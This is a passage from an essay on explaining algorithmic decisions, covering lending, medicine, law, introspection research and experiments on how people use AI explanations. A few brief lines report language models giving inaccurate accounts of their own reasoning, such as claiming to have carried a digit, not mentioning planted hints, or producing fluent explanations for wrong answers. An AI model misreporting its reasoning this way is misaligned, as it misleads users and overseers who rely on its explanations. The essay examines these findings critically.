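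To see how this can happen, imagine two banks that score people on income alone, and both give 0.6 to an income of 40,000 and 0.2 to an income of 30,000. When an applicant earning 30,000 is compared with someone earning 40,000, completeness requires income's share to be −0.4 at both banks. But at one bank the score rises steadily with income, while at the other it dips just above 30,000 before it climbs, so an applicant who earned 500 more would score worse. The applicant can't tell from the −0.4 which bank they are dealing with. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that people should first decide what they want to know, and that running the model again on altered inputs then often answers the question better than a complicated attribution.

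This conclusion favours counterfactual explanations. They also come after the decision and are not unique, but they are claims about the bank's own model, and the bank can check each one by running the model on the altered file. They are true only of that model, so if the bank retrains it next spring, an applicant who has worked up to 37,500 may find that the threshold has moved.

Cynthia Rudin, who told Nautilus that researchers may pick the explanation they want, rejects explaining black boxes when the stakes are high. In a 2019 article she argued that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the model itself, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. She concludes that designers should build models that people can read from the start. Her example is a three-line rule that uses age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether the police will arrest a defendant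 again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use. Babic and Cohen agree with her about readable models but think they are sometimes less accurate, and that it is better to accept this openly than to accept "fool's gold". For images and free text, a readable model that performs as well may not exist.

The argument that inexact explanations must be wrong resembles Yampolskiy's dilemma and has the same answer, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. The case for readable models is stronger when the data are a table of a few dozen facts, as in most lending. But Rudin's remedy of using readable models addresses only inscrutability. Her three-line rule counts against young men because of their age and sex, and the bank's rule about capital letters is as readable as a model can be. A readable model lets people see such a rule and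 argue about it, but they still have to work out the arguments for themselves.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) defends the simplified models that Rudin and the others attack. He argues that understanding, unlike explanation in the strict scientific sense, doesn't require everything in an account to be true. Scientists understand gases partly through models in which molecules are points without size. A simplified model of a network could help a doctor or a parole officer in the same way, provided its makers design it for those users rather than for other programmers.

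The comparison is partly fair, but physicists know roughly when the size of the molecules starts to matter. A refused applicant similarly needs to know whether the part the simplified model gets wrong could have changed the decision, and LIME and SHAP do not normally provide that information. Páez also assumed that nobody can trace a network's decisions to particular causal paths inside it. Anthropic's researchers have since partly done so for some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers, but no bank can yet offer such tracing routinely.

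### Asking for a justification instead

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu conclude that people should stop asking opaque models for motivating reasons and instead ask the humans who use them for normative ones. They argue that people subject to automated decisions have a right to a justification rather than an explanation. On their account, a decision is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how using the model distributes expected benefits and harms. If the model is also reliable, they argue, people can trust it without understanding it.

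They compare this to an appeal court, where the judges ask whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and don't try to find out what really moved her. They mention an exception in a note. If somebody showed that the trial judge had taken a bribe, her real motive would matter, however good her written reasons were.

In Babic and colleagues' main example, a system ranks 100 patients who need a kidney. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The system puts all the white patients first and ranks Tom, one of the Black patients, 57th. This looks impossible to justify, but Babic and colleagues suggest that someone might defend it if the system had drawn lots, since everyone would have had the same chance. They doubt that lots are a good way to allocate kidneys in ordinary times, but leave open how to weigh fair procedures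 against fair results.

To use that defence, the hospital would have to show that it had drawn lots. A fair draw would put all fifty white patients ahead of all fifty Black patients about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so Tom would be right not to accept this without evidence. Whether the hospital can justify the ranking this way depends on what caused it. Justification also depends on the cause in another example from Babic and colleagues, an otherwise excellent system for allocating organs that reduces people's chances if they drive a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't always increase trust. That is true here, but the patients who lose trust are right to, and they could hardly have objected to the rule about cars without finding out that it existed.

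Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The black box problem revisited*, propose building the justification into the machine. One module would learn from past cases and propose a legal decision, much as an experienced judge has a hunch. A second module would then look for legal rules and arguments that support it. If it found none, it would reject the proposal and the first module would try again. Brożek and colleagues think it doesn't matter how a decision came about, as long as somebody can defend it afterwards.

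This would catch decisions nobody could defend. The harder cases are those with a good argument for either outcome. Suppose two people have identical records, each with one missed payment and a recent rise in salary. The bank's machine refuses one, with the missed payment as the stated reason, and approves the other, with the salary as the stated reason. Each decision has an acceptable justification, but at least one of the two people has a complaint, because the bank has treated like cases differently. To rule that out, someone has to compare the decisions or know the rule that produced them.

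Robbins, a philosopher of technology, argues that an explanation helps us judge a decision only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, and that if we know this, we could write those considerations into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that we can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to admit students on grades and test scores alone and still need data to find the best combination. Likewise, a bank may know that it should consider income and missed payments, but it can learn only from records of past loans whether a missed payment should lower an applicant's score by 0.5 or 0.2.

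Explanation and justification are therefore less opposed than the slogan about rights suggests. Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI treats explanation as a way for people to assess whether a decision is justified. Babic and colleagues are right that explanations often don't help people do this, and that a list of causes is never enough by itself. But if nobody has checked a justification against the causes of the decision, it may justify a different decision from the one that was made.

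### What people with power owe

The arguments so far concern an individual's need for explanation, but the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that a whole political community needs it. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) starts from the fact that governments and companies use computer systems to exercise power over people, for example by allocating welfare, influencing who is jailed before trial or deciding what others get to read. This power raises three questions: what its holders use it for, how they use it, and who gave them the right. The last two remain even when a decision is good.

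Lazar argues that governing power is legitimate only if reasonably competent citizens can find out that it is. He imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables at random by computer, tells only the people chosen, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish. The stranger may be a constable, but no one can verify it, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority. If legitimacy depends on people being able to check it, those in power must be able to explain who makes decisions and how.

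He thinks officials should be able to say which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the outcome, and which people are responsible. He does not think this requires a technical account of every weight. In his view, officials owe this explanation mainly to the public, and they need not explain each decision in advance if they could do so when asked.

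The Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits, based on averages of their incomes. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, had an average income of 1,000 dollars a fortnight over the whole year. The system would treat them as if they had earned that much while unemployed, and calculate that they owed money. The calculation was simple arithmetic and involved no neural network. The people who received the letters needed to know that the government was averaging their incomes, because it had no legal right to calculate debts that way.

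Lazar also uses this argument to answer those who think justification is enough. A wise dictator who could justify every decree would still be a dictator. And a duty to give only justifications would not apply when a decision has none, which is when people most need to know how it was made. Some object that patients sensibly prefer an effective treatment to one that can be explained. Lazar answers that doctors can test treatments in trials and usually want what their patients want. Neither is true of a system that advises judges on whom to detain. Its advice can't be tested in the same way because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if free.

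Lazar's argument is most convincing for governments and for companies that nobody can avoid. It is less clear that a small bank governs its customers when they can go to another bank. The argument is stronger if every bank buys its scores from the same agency. It also implies that officials should not govern with a system if they cannot say what it bases its decisions on, so it doesn't support the idea that people should stop asking for explanations of systems that are hard to explain.

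### What European law requires

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to explanation. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but people can then still give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system.

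The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit insufficient. The court ruled that Article 15 gives such people a right to an explanation. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either.

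The court added that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, so a bank that told the first loan applicant about the 37,500 and the missed payment would have a good case that it had complied. A company that says an explanation would reveal trade secrets has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

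Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's credit. The decision must seriously affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR's rules, Article 86 covers cases where a person made the final decision with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

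Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for some systems to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, but it depends on the Act's classification of systems as high-risk, so people will probably not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

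Neither law expressly requires a bank to show that the facts it used are fair grounds for a decision. The woman who typed her name in lower case could find out that this counted against her. To argue that it shouldn't have, she would have to contest the decision under Article 22 or bring a discrimination claim, which would require evidence about whom the rule affects.

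## Whether explanation is needed: the comparison with people and with tested reliability

When a loan officer turns someone down, nobody asks to see what happened in the officer's brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people who insist on seeing inside an algorithm are therefore applying a double standard. In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human judges could not meet that standard either.

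Zerilli and colleagues take their own standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to explain what something does: by what it is physically made of, by how its parts are designed to work together, or by what it believes and wants. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she overspent last week and wants to save for a house, those reasons explain her choice, and an account of her neurons would not help. Zerilli and colleagues think courts and public offices rely on explanations of this kind. A sentencing judge can say how much weight she gave each factor, but not how her brain arrived at those weights, and appeal courts are reluctant to overrule a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest. On this view, an algorithm that reports how much each factor counted, or what change would have altered the result, already gives the kind of explanation we ask of people.

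Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanation and object only to making it a right to see a system's inner workings. They accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be fair if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people. But their comparison of machines with people depends on how poorly people know their own reasons.

### How well people know their own reasons

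Much of the evidence goes back to a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

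In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when Nisbett and Wilson later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect, but these reports were a poor guide to the actual effect. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for others the number who reported one was more than twice the number the cue had probably influenced.

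Researchers later used the same design on language models, planting hints in their prompts, and got a similar result. However, Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't show how often people are wrong in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether people knew what had caused their decision, when introspection could at most reveal the act of deciding. That may be a good defence of introspection, but it does little to help a rejected applicant, who wants to know what caused the decision.

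Experiments on choice blindness seem to show that people can be wrong even about what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face. In some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some people justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

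But people may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a screen and swapped 8 of each person's choices. The participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, the participants picked out 84% of the swapped trials and rarely picked one that had not been swapped. Their pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at others, even in trials where they did not object. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

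The result was weaker with black-and-white photographs of faces, which are closer to what the original study used. With these, 23 people objected to 60% of the swaps but could pick out only 43% afterwards. Still, the experiments suggest that choice blindness is partly politeness or confusion about what the experimenter wants. People therefore seem less ignorant of their own minds, but their explanations don't seem more reliable, since eight of the ten who never objected said they had invented reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen.

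People are much better at reporting what drove their choices when the options have clearly listed features. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine ways, such as the size of a home or the quality of its kitchen. Participants then reported how much each feature had counted, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reported and fitted weights rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

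About half the participants in the studies of homes used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when these people were excluded. Participants could also have worked out their weights by remembering their choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. The participants were more accurate than these observers, so they apparently knew something about their weights that the observers could not learn from the choices.

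These findings are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's. Morris and colleagues asked about features that people knew they were considering, whereas nobody in the shop was considering which stockings lay on the right. A loan officer can therefore probably say fairly accurately how much she cares about income and missed payments, but she may not know that an applicant's clothes or accent also influence her. Zerilli and colleagues are right that her explanation may omit such an influence, but it is likely to be more accurate than the experiments they rely on suggest.

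### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

Some philosophers reply that giving a reason also changes what a person does next. Suppose a manager rejects an applicant for lack of experience and a week later hires somebody with less. Her colleagues will call her inconsistent. Most people want to avoid this, so they tend to act on the reasons they have given. Philosophers call this mindshaping. Some evidence for it comes from research on choice blindness. People who had been tricked into defending a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In an experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, people who had unknowingly endorsed the opposite of their political opinion often still held the new opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

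So a person's explanation can become true even if it was false at first. This can't happen with an explanation from a program such as LIME, because LIME has no influence on the bank's network. If LIME wrongly indicates that the network relies on age, that error will not make the network start relying on age.

This difference is real, but it helps the manager's next applicants more than the one she has already rejected. If her actual reason was his accent, the explanation she gave him is still false. The difference is also smaller for language models than for LIME. A model's written reasoning can affect its answer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 became more honest in tests after its developers trained it to write reflections on honesty.

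Another reply is that engineers can look inside a machine and change it, which nobody can do with a loan officer. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and the plane's software pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, one could say that the software believed the plane was climbing too steeply and wanted to correct it. But investigators needed to know that the system relied on a single sensor. On this argument, people may demand more explanation from machines because more is available, and because the designers are responsible for what they built.

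The crash shows that an explanation in terms of beliefs and wants can miss the most important fact. But people wrote the Boeing software and could read its design, whereas nobody designed the method inside a trained network. The argument therefore supports asking for whatever engineers can find out about that method, but not rejecting every network they can't fully explain.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but denies that this makes them equally acceptable. The opaque processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, are much the same in everyone, and fail in ways we have had a long time to learn. Opaque AI systems vary with their data and goals, and they change quickly. Hill's extreme example is a system that satisfies its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which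 no human manager would do. His more ordinary worry is that people will go on being racist in predictable ways while machines will be racist in new ways that are harder to detect.

Hill perhaps exaggerates how uniform people are, since two judges can give very different sentences for the same crime. But people don't mistake a panda for a gibbon because of a pattern too faint for them to see. If machines do follow a logic of their own, that is a reason to ask for more explanation of their decisions, because we can't fill the gaps with what we know about ourselves. Writers such as Fazi conclude from the same difference that asking for explanations may be pointless.

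Lawyers have a version of this dispute, over what they call the universal inscrutability argument. The argument is that brains are as inaccessible as neural networks, so the law should require no more explanation from a machine than it already requires from officials. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, defend this view against Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who argue that the reasons an official actually considered matter in administrative law. Sarid and Ben-Zvi say people are not black boxes in that respect, because it is normal to ask them for their reasons and examine the answers.

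Slosser and Olsen reply that the legal question is whether the decision was justified, not what went on in the official's mind. An official who explains a decision speaks for an institution, and has to reconstruct the institution's reasons instead of reporting her own. They think that if a machine can produce reasons as good as hers, it doesn't matter that the machine has no motives.

Slosser and Olsen's account of what officials do when they write up a decision is plausible. However, they would judge the reasons by something like a Turing test, in which the machine passes if its reasons are as good as a person's. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 would have passed, even though it hadn't done so. Slosser and Olsen also note that people fit explanations to their decisions afterwards, and that this is a major reason why the law requires decisions to be open to review. A reviewer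 who sees only well-written reasons can't tell whether anything else influenced the result.

### Trusting a tested record

People also trust many things they can't explain because these things have worked before. Patients took aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed a theory of this kind of trust, called computational reliabilism, for computer simulations that are opaque in Humphreys's sense. It adapts an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who sees a tree is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. In the same way, Durán and Formanek argue, a person can be justified in believing the result of a reliable computation without following its steps.

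The person still needs grounds for thinking that the computation is reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four, none of which requires anyone to follow the computation itself. The first is verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether the result holds when the model's assumptions change. The third is the history of similar methods, including their failures, and the fourth is the judgement of experts who build and use them.

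Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine. They argue that doctors can be justified in trusting the result of an opaque but reliable system, but that trusting a result isn't enough to justify acting on it. For example, a system may correctly detect a slow-growing cancer in a 90-year-old man, but whether to operate depends on what he wants from his remaining years, which tests of the system's accuracy can't determine.

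A system's overall accuracy can also hide poor results for some groups. Suppose a system diagnoses 950 of 1,000 patients correctly. It might be right about 890 of the 900 patients under 80 but only 60 of the 100 who are 80 or older. Telling an 85-year-old woman that the system is 95% accurate would mislead her, because it is only 60% accurate for people her age. Her hospital can discover this by measuring accuracy separately for each age group, but only if it thinks to check age. There are countless other ways to group the patients, and another hospital may have patients unlike any of those 1,000.

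A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did worse on images from hospitals outside its training data. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. On new images from these two places, the network had a 93% chance of scoring a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. On images from hospitals in Indiana, the chance was 82%.

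The network could apparently identify which hospital an image came from. When Zech and colleagues trained networks to do only that, the networks were right more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image, which looks different in different hospitals. Pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, so the hospital was a useful clue to the diagnosis. Ranking the images by hospital alone would have scored 86% on the first test.

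A reliabilist can answer that it was just another test, on the Indiana images, that exposed the problem. This is true, and it is a good argument for testing medical systems at hospitals that did not supply the training data. But the poor result in Indiana did not by itself reveal what was wrong. Once researchers suspect the markers, they can cover them and test again, or look for other clues to which hospital an image came from. With a partial explanation, researchers therefore know which tests to run, and they can better judge how far a good record extends. We can infer that a radiologist who does well at Mount Sinai will probably do well in Indiana, because we know that she is looking at the lungs.

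### Proofs that a computer can check

People can trust a mathematical result without an explanation of how a machine found it or a record of the machine's earlier successes. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* with 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

A proof in Lean starts from definitions and statements already accepted, and each new step has to follow by one of a fixed set of rules. One rule is that Q follows from P and "if P then Q". For example, if a proof has established that a number is divisible by 6, and that any number divisible by 6 is divisible by 3, the next line can state that the number is divisible by 3. If the next line instead states that the number is divisible by 4, Lean's checker rejects it. The checker does this without any information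 about the purpose of the step or where the proof is going, so it can approve a proof of a million steps that no human has read.

Lean's kernel, which makes the final check, is small enough for experts to examine closely. People who trust the kernel don't have to trust the model, which could have found the proof by insight, by luck or by a procedure nobody will ever understand. Like the forced checkmate in Yampolskiy's chess example, the proof justifies the result without showing how the model found it.

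People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Lean, for instance, defines division by zero to give zero, so "1/0 = 0" is a theorem there, but a reader could mistake it for a discovery about ordinary division. The checker can catch errors only in results that somebody has translated into Lean. According to The Next Web's report on the manuscripts, OpenAI warned that the untranslated results could contain errors.

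Mathematicians may also be dissatisfied with a certified proof. They often want to know why a theorem is true so that they can use the idea elsewhere, and they may spend years studying a proof that a computer verified in minutes. But others can rely on the theorem in the meantime.

A bank can't check its loan decisions the way Lean checks a proof, because no set of axioms implies that an applicant will repay. The bank can only lend the money and wait, and if it refuses the loan, it never finds out whether it was right. A computer could check that the bank applied its rules correctly, including the one that penalises names typed in lower case, but it couldn't prove that the rules are good. A biopsy or the course of the illness may eventually show whether a diagnosis was right, but doctors would hardly need the network's opinion if they had a quick, safe and conclusive test.

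Without such a checker, people have to rely on the system's record or examine the individual decision themselves. An explanation might help them examine it, for example by showing a doctor that a metal marker influenced the network's output, but experiments are needed to test whether explanations help in practice.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Zerilli and colleagues mention an experiment, published in 1978, that gives some reason for doubt. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to push in at a photocopier. People agreed more often when the request ended with "because I have to make copies", although everyone in the queue had to make copies. This empty reason worked only for small favours. When the person wanted to copy 20 pages, it made no difference, but a real reason, being in a rush, still helped.

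In early studies, people made better decisions when they saw AI explanations, but the AI was more accurate than the people, so anything that made them follow it more often would have improved their results. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore used AI systems about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered law school entrance exam questions. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

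Explanations did not help the second group tell good advice from bad. On some tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve the results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found much the same in medicine. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems from written case histories and X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for everyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

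| What the clinicians saw | Change from their 73% accuracy without AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal AI, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Normal AI with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased AI, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations of the biased predictions pointed to areas unrelated to the diagnosis, so clinicians had a chance to notice that something was wrong. The small benefit could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

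Some explanations help people reject wrong advice from an AI. In five studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to solve mazes with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In some conditions, the AI also marked its route. In difficult mazes, people who saw the route were less likely to accept a wrong answer, because following a marked route is much easier than finding one. In easy mazes, the marked route made little difference, because people could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the route.

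In the same year, Fok and Weld argued from results like these that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the AI's answer. A route through a maze does this because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows which part of the image influenced the network's answer, but a doctor still has to make the diagnosis to find out whether that answer was right.

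Language models make the problem harder because their explanations are fluent even when their answers are wrong. Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions, and varied whether the answers were correct and whether they came with explanations or sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when there were sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. This fits Fok and Weld's view, since people can look up a source, and can notice a contradiction if they read carefully. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) also found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

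Nearly all these experiments test one person deciding one case at a time, usually within a few minutes. They give good reason to doubt that a doctor with an explanation on her screen will protect patients from a biased model, but they don't show that explanations are useless to an auditor who can compare hundreds of them. A clinician who sees a strange patch highlighted on one old man's X-ray may think nothing of it, but somebody who sees the same patch highlighted for every patient over 80 has found the bias. Anthropic's researchers used explanations in this way when repeated mentions of Russian led them to faulty training data. An auditor can also use explanations to decide what to test next, even if they aren't convincing on their own.
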